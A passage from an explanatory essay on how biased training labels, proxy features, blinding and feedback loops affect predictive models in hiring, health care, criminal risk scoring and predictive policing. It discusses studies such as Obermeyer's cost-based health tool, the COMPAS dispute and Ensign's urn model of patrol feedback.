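Deleting the group column therefore achieved very little. District is unrelated to qualification in this example, but it predicts the label because the managers' decisions depended on group, and group is correlated with district. If the firm deleted district as well, the learned rate would be 60% for every qualified applicant, and the same cut-off would hire all of them. But the match with past decisions would fall from 83% to 80%, so a developer who went by that figure would put district back.

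The cut-off also made the gap much wider, because it means hiring every applicant with a learned rate of 76% and none with a rate of 44%. The managers' hiring rates differed by 40 percentage points, and the model's differ by 80. The learned rates alone would not have widened the gap. If the firm held a lottery in which each applicant's chance of a job equalled the learned rate, it would hire about 73% of the qualified people in A and 47% of those in B, a smaller gap than the managers left.

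With the model, the firm also hires fewer people, 500 instead of 600, but the gap would still be much wider than before if it filled the other 100 places at random from the qualified people in district 2. It would then hire 92% of the qualified people in A and 28% of those in B. With a cut-off of 40%, however, it would hire everyone qualified in both groups, so biased labels don't always lead to biased decisions.

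Isley and colleagues found the same effects in real applications. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy from the 2025–26 cycle, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated the scores as the truth. They then biased the scores by raising men's and lowering women's by an average of b points each. They converted the application documents into *embeddings*, which are long lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and used these to train models on the altered scores.

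The data had no gender column, but the embeddings still contained information about gender. A model trained to predict gender from them had an AUC of 99.6%, meaning it correctly ranked 99.6% of random pairs of a man and a woman. When Isley and colleagues first removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender from the documents, the AUC was still 81.3%.

To measure the bias in the predicted scores, they rewrote each application in a male and a female version and compared the two. In theory the average difference should be

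difference = baseline + 2b × (p_m − p_f).

The terms p_m and p_f are the average probabilities that the applicant is male, judging from the male and the female version. Isley and colleagues estimated p_m − p_f as 0.91, so about nine-tenths of the bias they put into the labels appeared in the predictions. The baseline, which is the difference that would appear without any added bias, was −0.64, so the model would have favoured women a little.

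They then simulated admitting the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores. As b rose, the share of women fell steeply, reaching practically zero when b was 2.5. The admitted class also got worse by the original scores, because less qualified men displaced more qualified women. A b of 2.5 is a very large bias, since it puts a woman five points behind an equally good man on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17. The actual admissions decisions appeared unbiased. The experiment shows how bias in the labels gets into the predictions, but it doesn't measure how biased real panels are.

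### How other features replace a missing column

Many proxies are harder to spot than district. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such feature reveals almost nothing, but a browsing history contains many. Suppose each feature alone identifies a person's gender correctly 60% of the time, and the features are independent. A majority vote of 25 of them would be right about 85% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98% of the time.

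Real features are rarely independent, so the problem can be smaller than this calculation suggests. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, studied the health records of more than five million American patients who had reported their race. Names and addresses helped predict race, but adding over 1,000 other features, including diagnoses, allergies and insurance plans, helped little more. They also cite less reassuring results from other researchers. Models have identified patients' race from X-ray images with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99. In mortgage data from Boston, the ordinary inputs to credit pricing predicted race better than ZIP codes did. Developers therefore need to measure how much their own features reveal rather than guess.

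An average correlation can also hide a strong proxy. Few women mention a women's chess club on a CV, so the phrase is only weakly correlated with gender across all applicants, but nearly everyone who mentions one is a woman. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, therefore proposes to test a feature by its most revealing value. Sharma works for Upstart, a company whose models lenders use, and measures how revealing a value is with Bayes' rule:

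odds of membership given the value = B × odds of membership beforehand.

B is the strength of the evidence. In the hiring example, living in district 2 multiplies the odds of belonging to group B by nine. Sharma holds B constant across groups because a rule that flagged only features with a value that identifies group members with 95% certainty would hardly ever protect a small minority. Reaching that certainty requires a B of only 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%.

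A feature that reveals group membership does no harm in this way if the model ignores that information. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) count a model as using a proxy only if some step in its calculation is strongly associated with the protected attribute and changing that step's result can change the output. A bank that lends only in two mostly white ZIP codes meets both conditions. A bank that lends in one mostly white and one mostly Black ZIP code uses the same feature, but its rule does not separate the races. Whether a model uses a proxy is a causal question about the model, not society, so an investigator can answer it by experiment. Collier's test at St George's was a simple experiment of this kind.

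Sharma notes that some proxies also help predict repayment, such as length of credit history, which can reveal age. Lenders usually drop a feature once they identify it as a proxy, which makes their predictions less accurate. A review in the online journal Jotwell quotes Barocas and Selbst's conclusion that in some contexts data miners "will never be able to disentangle legitimate and proscribed criteria".

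### Does it help to remove the protected attribute?

Removing the protected attribute, often called *blinding* or "fairness through unawareness", has had disappointing results. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that deleting gender from a standard income dataset changed almost nothing about the models' accuracy or the difference in how they treated men and women. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested blinding in four policy settings. Blinding somewhat reduced disparities in school crowdfunding and student outcomes but did not eliminate them. It made no difference to models for housing safety, and it made models for the mental health of prison inmates somewhat less fair on average.

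*Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that a model could reconstruct gender from financial variables after gender was removed from the data, and concludes that blinding is fundamentally flawed. The reconstruction shows that the data still contain information about gender, but by the standard of Datta and colleagues, it does not by itself show that a credit model uses that information.

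Blinding can also do harm, because the same fact may mean different things in different groups. Suppose a lender profits only from applicants whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds. In group A, 90% of people who recently moved house repay, while 30% of those who did not move repay. In group B, the rates are reversed. If the groups are of equal size and half of each has moved, a lender that can see group membership will lend to the movers in A and the non-movers in B. A blinded lender sees a repayment rate of 60% among both movers and non-movers, so it lends to nobody. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) proves more generally that blinding can leave both groups and the bank worse off. The figures in this example are extreme, but milder versions are plausible. *Classification* gives the example of medication, which sometimes depends on race because race correlates with underlying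 causes.

Kleinberg and colleagues apply the argument to discrimination. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students from group B, so a student who deserves an 8 out of 10 gets a 6. A model that predicts college grades from letters and group membership will learn that a 6 for a student from group B predicts the same grades as an 8 for a student from group A, and will adjust for it. A model without group membership has to give everyone with a 6 the same prediction, which is too low for the students from group B.

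But whether giving the model the group column helps depends on where the bias is. In the letters example, the bias is in a feature, and the label, college grades, is assumed to be sound. In the hiring example, the bias is in the label, so adding the group column makes things worse. The model can then copy the managers' preference exactly, and with a 50% cut-off it selects every qualified person in A and nobody in B. A developer therefore needs to ask how the features and the label came about before deciding whether to include the protected attribute.

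Leaving an attribute out of a model is also different from never recording it. The Commission for Racial Equality recommended that the national application form ask about racial origin. Without that information, nobody could compare the share of minority students at a medical school with their share among its applicants. The editorial on St George's called it ironic that minorities should have to identify themselves on the form to be protected.

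## What does accuracy prove when the label is biased?

Supporters of the correlation defence want models judged by how well they predict. Developers usually measure this on cases they set aside before training. The test can expose a model that has memorised its training cases or relies on coincidences in them. But the test cases come from the same records as the training cases, so any bias in the label is in both.

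### Why the test misses the error

Suppose supervisors rate employees from 1 to 5 and give one group half a point less than its work deserves. A model trained on the ratings learns to predict half a point less for that group. The group's held-out ratings are also half a point too low, so the predictions look right. A model that predicted the deserved ratings would appear to be wrong about everyone in the group. Collecting more ratings would only give a more precise estimate of the biased rating. In the hiring example, too, the biased model matched more of the managers' past decisions than the rule "hire everyone qualified" did.

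Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives a British example. The Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect benefit fraud, but fraud depends on a claimant's intent, which is hard to establish. The department instead used a label that recorded whether a claim contained any inaccuracy, including honest mistakes. A model could predict this label accurately and still send investigators to people who find the forms difficult. Independent investigations later found that the system's errors varied systematically with characteristics such as age and disability.

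To find this kind of error, researchers need a second measure of the true outcome that doesn't share the error, at least for some of the people. They rarely have one, but a team studying an American hospital did.

### A health tool that predicted costs

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because these programmes are expensive, they use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital.

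The sample covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The tool calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

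The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the label was the total cost of a patient's care in the following year. The tool was well *calibrated* on cost, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score had about the same costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who used costs to check the tool for racial bias would have found very little.

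Obermeyer and colleagues also had the patients' medical records. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

This happened because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to take time off work or travel to a clinic. Distrust of doctors and discrimination by them may also have contributed. Because spending differed, an accurate prediction of cost had to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

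To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no tool could have known in advance, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the gap than as what a new tool would achieve.

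A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three models, which differed only in their labels, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. "Avoidable" costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs found in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions found there | Black share of the top 3% |
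|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models was the best at predicting the label it was trained on. A developer who compared them by how well they predicted cost would have chosen the one that selected the fewest Black patients and found the least illness.

Doctors did little to correct the tool. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

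The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the features and training process but replacing the label with an index that combined health and cost. The new label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They then began working with the manufacturer, without pay, to improve a future version.

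The improved model still only found correlations, which gives the correlation defence some support. But somebody had to know how patients come to receive care to notice that cost was a poor measure of need.

Later work suggests that the problem is still common. The review *Bias in AI systems* (2026) reports that racial bias in clinical risk scores commonly comes from using billing codes to represent how ill patients are. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) gives consensus recommendations that the makers of health datasets explain who chose each label and how, and identify labels with a high risk of bias. One of its examples of a derived label is health-care cost used as a measure of need.

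*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method for comparing possible labels. With total cost as the label, the data of high-risk Black and White patients differed significantly. This difference was no longer detectable when chronic conditions were the label, although differences remained among lower-risk patients. Changing the label therefore seems to have helped most among high-risk patients, the group from which the programme selects.

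### When a better test result means worse predictions

Developers often add every available feature, on the assumption that extra information can't hurt. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, whose example of arrests and neighbourhoods showed how this can go wrong, also derived a formula for the damage. Let X be the features already in the model, Z the new feature, Y the label and Y* the true outcome. Let f(X, Z) be the best prediction of the label from all the features. Adding Z changes the expected squared error in predicting the true outcome by

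change in true error = G − 2C.

G is the reduction in error on the label, which is roughly the improvement a developer sees on the test. C is the average covariance between f(X, Z) and Y* among people with the same X. It measures how closely the differences the new feature introduces follow the true outcome.

If the label is perfect, C equals G, so the true error falls by exactly as much as the error on the label. With a biased label, C can be much smaller. Suppose G is 4 and C is 1.5. The developer sees the error on the label fall by 4, but the true error rises by 1. The true error rises even though the new predictions are positively correlated with the truth, because the feature has made the model vary its predictions more than the truth justifies.

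The researchers found this effect in synthetic health records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which were designed to preserve the patterns in the real ones. They trained two models to predict costs, one using 150 features, including past costs and demographics, and the other using only the 128 that described current health. However many places the programme had, the model with fewer features found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients.

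The researchers could not do the same with crime, because nobody has a record of every offence. Instead, they took 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county and simulated who would reoffend under different assumptions about neighbourhoods. Leaving out neighbourhood improved the model if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, but including it helped if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest data do not show which assumption is right. The researchers suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group where possible, which may provide enough data to compare models even if it is too little to train one.

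### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. In Broward County, Florida, officials used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (ProPublica, 2016) compared the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014 with their arrests over the next two years. ProPublica treated scores of 5 or more, which Northpointe labelled medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

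| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Higher scores among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Low scores among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
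| New arrests among those with higher scores (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates, finding that among people who didn't reoffend, or at least weren't arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher score. Northpointe replied that a higher score meant much the same for both groups, since about 60% of the people in each group who received one were arrested again. Other researchers found that the scores were also calibrated by race.

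*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the journalists had assembled their two-year data. The mistake raised the overall share of people with a new arrest from 36.2% to 45.1%. This affects the positive predictive values but makes little difference to the false positive and false negative rates.

Both sides had described the data correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why their figures conflict, using the identity

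FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people without the labelled outcome whom the tool flags as high risk.
- p is the base rate, the share of the group with the labelled outcome.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the outcome.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the tool fails to flag.

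The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR). For each of these, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. The false positive rate is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, where the base rate is 50%, the tool flags 300 of the 500 people who will have a new arrest and 200 of the other 500, so the false positive rate is 40%. In the second group, where the base rate is 30%, it flags 180 of the 300 who will have a new arrest and 120 of the other 700, so the false positive rate is 17%. If the base rates differ, no tool that makes mistakes can have the same PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups.

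Unequal false positive rates can arise in a tool whose warnings are equally reliable for each group, as long as the base rates differ, so they don't by themselves show that the tool is biased. The identity doesn't show that the tool is fair either, because it holds whatever the reason the base rates differ, even if the only reason is that the police made more arrests in one group.

The error rates also matter to defendants, whatever caused those rates. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged defendants a harsher penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average penalties differ by the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If being flagged had added 30 days in jail, Black defendants in ProPublica's table who were not rearrested would have spent about six more days in jail, on average, than White defendants who were not rearrested.

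### Are arrests a fair measure of crime?

Both sides of the dispute used arrests to decide whether a prediction was right. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in the first group, half in the second, and no innocent people. The rearrest rates are then 30% and 20%. A tool that scored everyone in the first group 30% and everyone in the second 20% would be perfectly calibrated for rearrest, even though the groups are equally likely to reoffend.

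Whether real arrest data have this bias depends on the crime. Ample evidence shows that police are more likely to arrest members of racial minorities for drug and traffic offences. Researchers have often treated arrests for violent crime as more trustworthy, partly because the racial mix of the people arrested roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe in surveys, and partly because officers have less discretion over whether to make an arrest.

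Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this assumption on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. For murder and rape, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates within the same state. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested White offenders at higher rates.

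Most of that difference arose because police made fewer arrests in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into less serious violent crimes against Black victims, or that people who have long experienced discriminatory policing may be less willing to cooperate. The direction of the racial difference also depended on which crimes they analysed, and the data exclude unreported crimes.

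These results complicate the usual criticism of COMPAS. Rearrest probably exaggerates how often Black people reoffend compared with White people for drug offences, but may understate it for robbery and assault. The main COMPAS score covers almost any new crime, so the net effect is hard to know. This uncertainty doesn't help the defence much, because a developer who doesn't know how far or in which direction the label is wrong can't say how accurately the tool predicts crime.

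Critics of fairness rules often say that adjusting a tool to treat groups more equally makes it less accurate, so more dangerous people go free. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, object that the tool becomes less accurate at predicting rearrest. If rearrest is a biased measure of crime, an adjusted tool might match the label less often and still predict crime just as well. They reanalysed the COMPAS data and concluded that fairness need not make the tool any less accurate at predicting crime.

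Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's objection to the measure is sound, but their conclusion is harder to establish. They acknowledge that reliable figures exist for who gets arrested but not for who commits crimes. Without the latter, neither they nor their opponents can measure how an adjustment affects predictions of crime.

### Testing whether a score predicts something else

Coston proposes a test that doesn't require knowing the true outcome. It comes from psychology, where a questionnaire about depression should predict depression better than it predicts anxiety, a property called *discriminant validity*. For a predictive model, the investigator picks a variable the score should not be predicting, such as race, and checks whether the score predicts the intended label better than it predicts that variable.

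The investigator uses some of the held-out cases to convert the score into separate probabilities for race and for the label. She then compares the two errors for each person in the remaining cases. If the errors for race are clearly larger than those for the label, the model passes. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the model may be at fault or the sample may be too small.

Coston tried this on a model that used law school applicants' test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The model passed for gender but not for race. Race was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of the students, ahead of first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam.

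That figure looks worse than it is, because 93% of the students were White. Even with a worthless score, one could predict that each student had a 93% chance of being White, which is close to the truth for nearly all of them, whereas a 50% chance of above-median grades isn't close to the truth for anyone. The AUC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. It was 0.89 for race but only 0.63 for first-year grades, so the score did separate students by race much better than by the outcome it was supposed to predict.

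COMPAS did not pass either. Its scores had an AUC of 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. The test was inconclusive for both age and race, though COMPAS narrowly missed the threshold for race (p = 0.0255, with 0.025 required). Even a clear pass would not have shown that COMPAS predicts crime, because the test assumes that rearrest is an acceptable label. The test can therefore identify some bad models, but passing it doesn't show that a model is good.

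### What if the label is sound?

A defender can reply that cost and rearrest are poor labels and that many others are much better. Loan default, for example, depends on whether payments reached the bank, not on anyone's opinion of the borrower. The bank's records will contain some mistakes, but random mistakes do much less harm than label bias.

The reply is right about measurement, as long as the bank treats late payers alike. If staff gave some customers another month and recorded others as defaulters straight away, the label would reflect the staff's preferences. A bank can check this fairly easily from the payment dates.

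Selective labels are a harder problem, since the bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and the bank approves 900 from group A and 100 from group B. Its model predicts repayment correctly for 90% of people in A and 60% in B, whether or not they got a loan. The model is then right about 87% of borrowers but only 75% of all applicants. The bank would see only the higher figure, and it might turn down many people in B who would have repaid. Ferrara similarly warns that a credit model can maximise overall profit while denying loans to creditworthy minority applicants.

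Reporting accuracy separately for each group would reveal some of this, but with only 100 borrowers from group B the estimate would be rough. It would also exclude the people the bank rejected, who may differ from those it accepted. A bank could check by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and recording how many repay, though it would probably lose money on some of these loans.

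Correct records of loan defaults can also reflect inequality. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that credit scores predict outcomes related to income, so they include disparities in jobs and pay. If the label is sound and the system is tested on the right people, high accuracy shows that its forecasts are good. Accuracy tests can't establish whether it is fair to act on those forecasts, because that is a moral question.

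## Does acting on the predictions entrench the bias?

An accuracy test compares predictions with existing records. Once an institution acts on the predictions, it also produces new records. A *feedback loop* occurs when a model's predictions change the data that developers later use to train or judge it.

Police find drugs mostly where they patrol, so a forecast that directs patrols also affects where the next records come from. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes several feedback loops in lending. A bank gets repayment labels only for the loans it approves. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, which changes her features the next time she applies. If a high interest rate helps cause a default, the bank's decision changes the label. In hiring, people who get jobs gain experience, so people who don't may look weaker when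 they apply again.

The invented hiring model with two districts shows how a loop can mislead a developer. That model hired every qualified person in district 1 and nobody in district 2, and it matched 83% of the managers' past decisions. Suppose the firm uses it for a year on similar applicants and then trains a new model on that year's decisions. Every qualified applicant from district 1 is now labelled "hired", and everyone else is labelled "rejected". The new model will match 100% of the test cases, but the firm will treat applicants exactly as before, and the model will still be right about qualification only 75% of the time.

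Entrenching a bias can mean three things. A model *reproduces* a gap between groups if its predictions show the same gap as its training data, which doesn't require a feedback loop. Acting on the predictions *preserves* a gap if it keeps evidence that would have corrected the gap out of the data, and *widens* a gap if the groups end up further apart than before.

### Two districts with the same crime

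*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) mathematically analyses a simple feedback loop in systems that use past crime records to decide where to send patrols. The paper represents the records as balls in an urn, with one colour for each of two districts. Each day, an officer draws a ball at random and patrols the district of that colour. If she finds a crime there, she returns the ball and adds another of the same colour.

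Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but the police start with six records from A and four from B, perhaps because they used to patrol A more. For simplicity, assume that every patrol finds one crime. The first patrol goes to A with a probability of 60%, so the expected number of records from A afterwards is 6.6 out of 11, which is still 60%. The same is true at every later step. If A has a share s of n records, its expected share after the next patrol is

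(s × n + s) / (n + 1) = s.

The expected share therefore stays at 60% however many patrols go out, and the new data never corrects the error.

The figure of 60% is an average over many imaginary cities. In any one city, A's share of the records settles near a value that depends on luck in the early patrols. Ensign and colleagues use a theorem under which this value is a random draw from a beta distribution, here with parameters 6 and 4. There is about a 25% chance that B ends up with more than half of the records, and about a 9% chance that A ends up with more than 80%. In either case, the police would have thousands of records and a steady figure, with little reason to doubt it. If the officer had chosen a district by tossing a coin each day, the records would have approached the correct 50%.

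A police chief might instead send every patrol to the district with the most records. District A would then have 16 of 20 records after ten patrols and 96 of 100 after ninety, and its share would keep rising towards 100%. This rule widens the original error, as the cut-off did in the hiring example, whereas proportional patrols preserve it on average.

Even when patrols are assigned in proportion to recorded crime, a slight difference between districts can concentrate them in one place. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% of the time in district B. If patrols are evenly split at first, B produces 52.4% of the new records, so it gets slightly more patrols. B's share of new records always exceeds its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets practically all the patrols, although it has only 52.4%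 of the crime.

Police also receive reports from residents, including those in places without a patrol. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight in this example, their formula gives B a long-run share of 53.6%. That is only about one percentage point too high, so the loop matters far less for crimes that victims usually report. The calculation assumes that residents of both districts are equally likely to report a crime.

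### Correcting for where the police went

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police should discard 90% of the records of crimes that patrols discover there and 10% of those from B. Suppose 100 patrols go out and one in five finds a crime in each district. The 90 patrols in A produce 18 records and the 10 in B produce two. After the correction, each district keeps 1.8 records on average, which matches their equal crime rates.

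The researchers tested the correction with figures from Oakland, California. One area had 609 past drug incidents on record and another had 379, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 new incidents per day. Without the correction, the simulated police eventually sent every patrol to the first area, which had only 56.7% of the two areas' estimated crime. With the correction, its share of patrols settled near 56.7%. Filtering the records in this way also helped a commercial forecasting algorithm, without any change to the algorithm.

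This gives the correlation defence some support, because the police can apply the correction without knowing why people commit crimes. But they need to know how their records came about. They must have a log of where patrols went and assume that a patrol finds the same share of crimes in each district. If officers in A search more people, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime there. The correction also fails if no patrol ever visits B, because the police then have no discoveries from B to keep.

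### A simulation of drug policing in Oakland

The Oakland figures and the algorithm came from an earlier paper, *To predict and serve* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). The algorithm belonged to PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to American police departments. It treats crimes rather like earthquakes, so that each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted risk nearby.

Lum and Isaac first needed a measure of drug crime that did not come from the police. They combined a 2011 national health survey with a simulated population that had Oakland's demographic make-up to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but in 2010 police recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

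They then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have sent police to each area. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, even though estimated drug use was roughly equal across races. At this stage the algorithm was only reproducing bias already in the records, because the simulated patrols had not yet added anything to them.

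To study the loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added these crimes to the data for the following days. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the targeted areas. Because the researchers chose the 20% figure, the result shows how the algorithm responds if extra patrols find extra crime, but not whether real patrols would find that much more.

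The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigated PredPol, noted that the study did not use any of the company's actual predictions. PredPol also did not forecast drug crime, and a representative explained in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that this was because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac replied that they had chosen drug crime because health surveys provide an independent measure of it. They acknowledged that people don't always use drugs where they live, but about 65% of the incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and the simulated loop did not depend on the survey estimates.

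The reply is fair, but PredPol's choice of crimes still matters. Drug records depend heavily on where officers look, whereas a burglary victim is likely to call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. A feedback loop in drug policing is therefore weak evidence that burglary forecasts create an equally strong one.

### A randomised trial in Los Angeles

Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department tested the algorithm on burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw determined whether the boxes came from the algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests under the two methods.

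| Division | Black share of arrests, analyst days | Black share of arrests, algorithm days | Arrests inside the boxes, analyst days | Arrests inside the boxes, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 11.5% | 10.8% | 33 | 61 |
| North Hollywood | 14.9% | 14.9% | 34 | 57 |
| Southwest | 66.4% | 67.3% | 102 | 208 |

The shares cover arrests of Black, Latino and white people across each whole division, and the North Hollywood figures adjust for an unequal number of days. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two methods (p = 0.70). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the algorithm's boxes also contained two to three times as many reported crimes. Arrests per crime were similar under both methods in North Hollywood and Southwest, and lower under the algorithm in Foothill.

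Inside the boxes, arrests of Black people rose from 82 to 182 and arrests of white people from 20 to 32. The racial mix of these arrests did not differ significantly either (p = 0.40), but with so few arrests the test could have missed a moderate difference. Brantingham and colleagues also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. According to The Markup, PredPol's founders conducted this research, so they had an interest in the result.

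The trial is good evidence that using the algorithm instead of analysts did not greatly change who was arrested in those divisions. It does not show that the analysts' choices or the arrests were fair, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. It was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Each division switched at random between algorithm days and analyst days, so crimes that police recorded on an algorithm day presumably influenced both the algorithm's and the analysts' later maps. A loop could therefore have affected both sets of maps without causing a difference between them.

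Patrols can also weaken a feedback loop. If they deter burglars, a patrolled place may produce fewer crime reports and then attract fewer patrols. At the average amount of patrolling, reported crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', though the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm was better.

The Oakland and Los Angeles studies are compatible because the first simulated a feedback loop in drug records and the second compared arrests while police targeted property crimes. Brantingham and colleagues themselves warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if forecasts rely on arrests or on crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

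In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), Semsar, Waters and colleagues looked for feedback loops over a longer period by simulating 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot maps, which send officers to places with many recent crimes. The simulated police learned of a crime if an officer in the neighbourhood detected it or, in four of the eight settings, if a resident reported it.

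On average, PredPol's algorithm distributed officers most evenly across neighbourhoods in six of the eight settings, but its distribution became more unequal over time in all eight. Inequality also grew in six settings with maps based on the last month of crimes, and in three with maps based on a longer history. Feedback loops can therefore occur without machine learning, and replacing the algorithm with an older method would not necessarily remove them.

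The direction of the racial bias depended on the data. With records of aggravated assault, the algorithm increasingly sent officers to Black neighbourhoods, but with records of all crimes it shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. Semsar and colleagues treated the police records as a complete list of crimes and ignored deterrence, so these results don't establish what would actually happen in Baltimore, but they show that a feedback loop doesn't necessarily increase the disadvantage of the group that suffered past discrimination.

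### Models that shape their own test

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction, they come from D(θ), where θ stands for the settings of the model in use. If an institution changes the model, it also changes the people and outcomes it will see. The relevant error is then the *performative risk*,

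PR(θ) = the average error of model θ on data from D(θ).

Developers often retrain a model when its accuracy falls. Retraining may eventually lead to a *performatively stable* model, which is the best predictor for the data that its own use produces, so training it again on those data would change nothing. A numerical version of Perdomo and colleagues' main example shows why this stability isn't reassuring.

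Suppose a bank lends to two groups of equal size. If its forecasts had no effect, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. But the bank offers better terms to people with good forecasts, so actual repayment rises one percentage point for every three points a forecast is above 50%, and falls one point for every three points it is below.

| Round | Forecasts for A and B | Actual repayment in A and B |
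|---|---|---|
| Before the model | None | 60% and 40% |
| First model | 60% and 40% | 63.3% and 36.7% |
| After retraining once | 63.3% and 36.7% | 64.4% and 35.6% |
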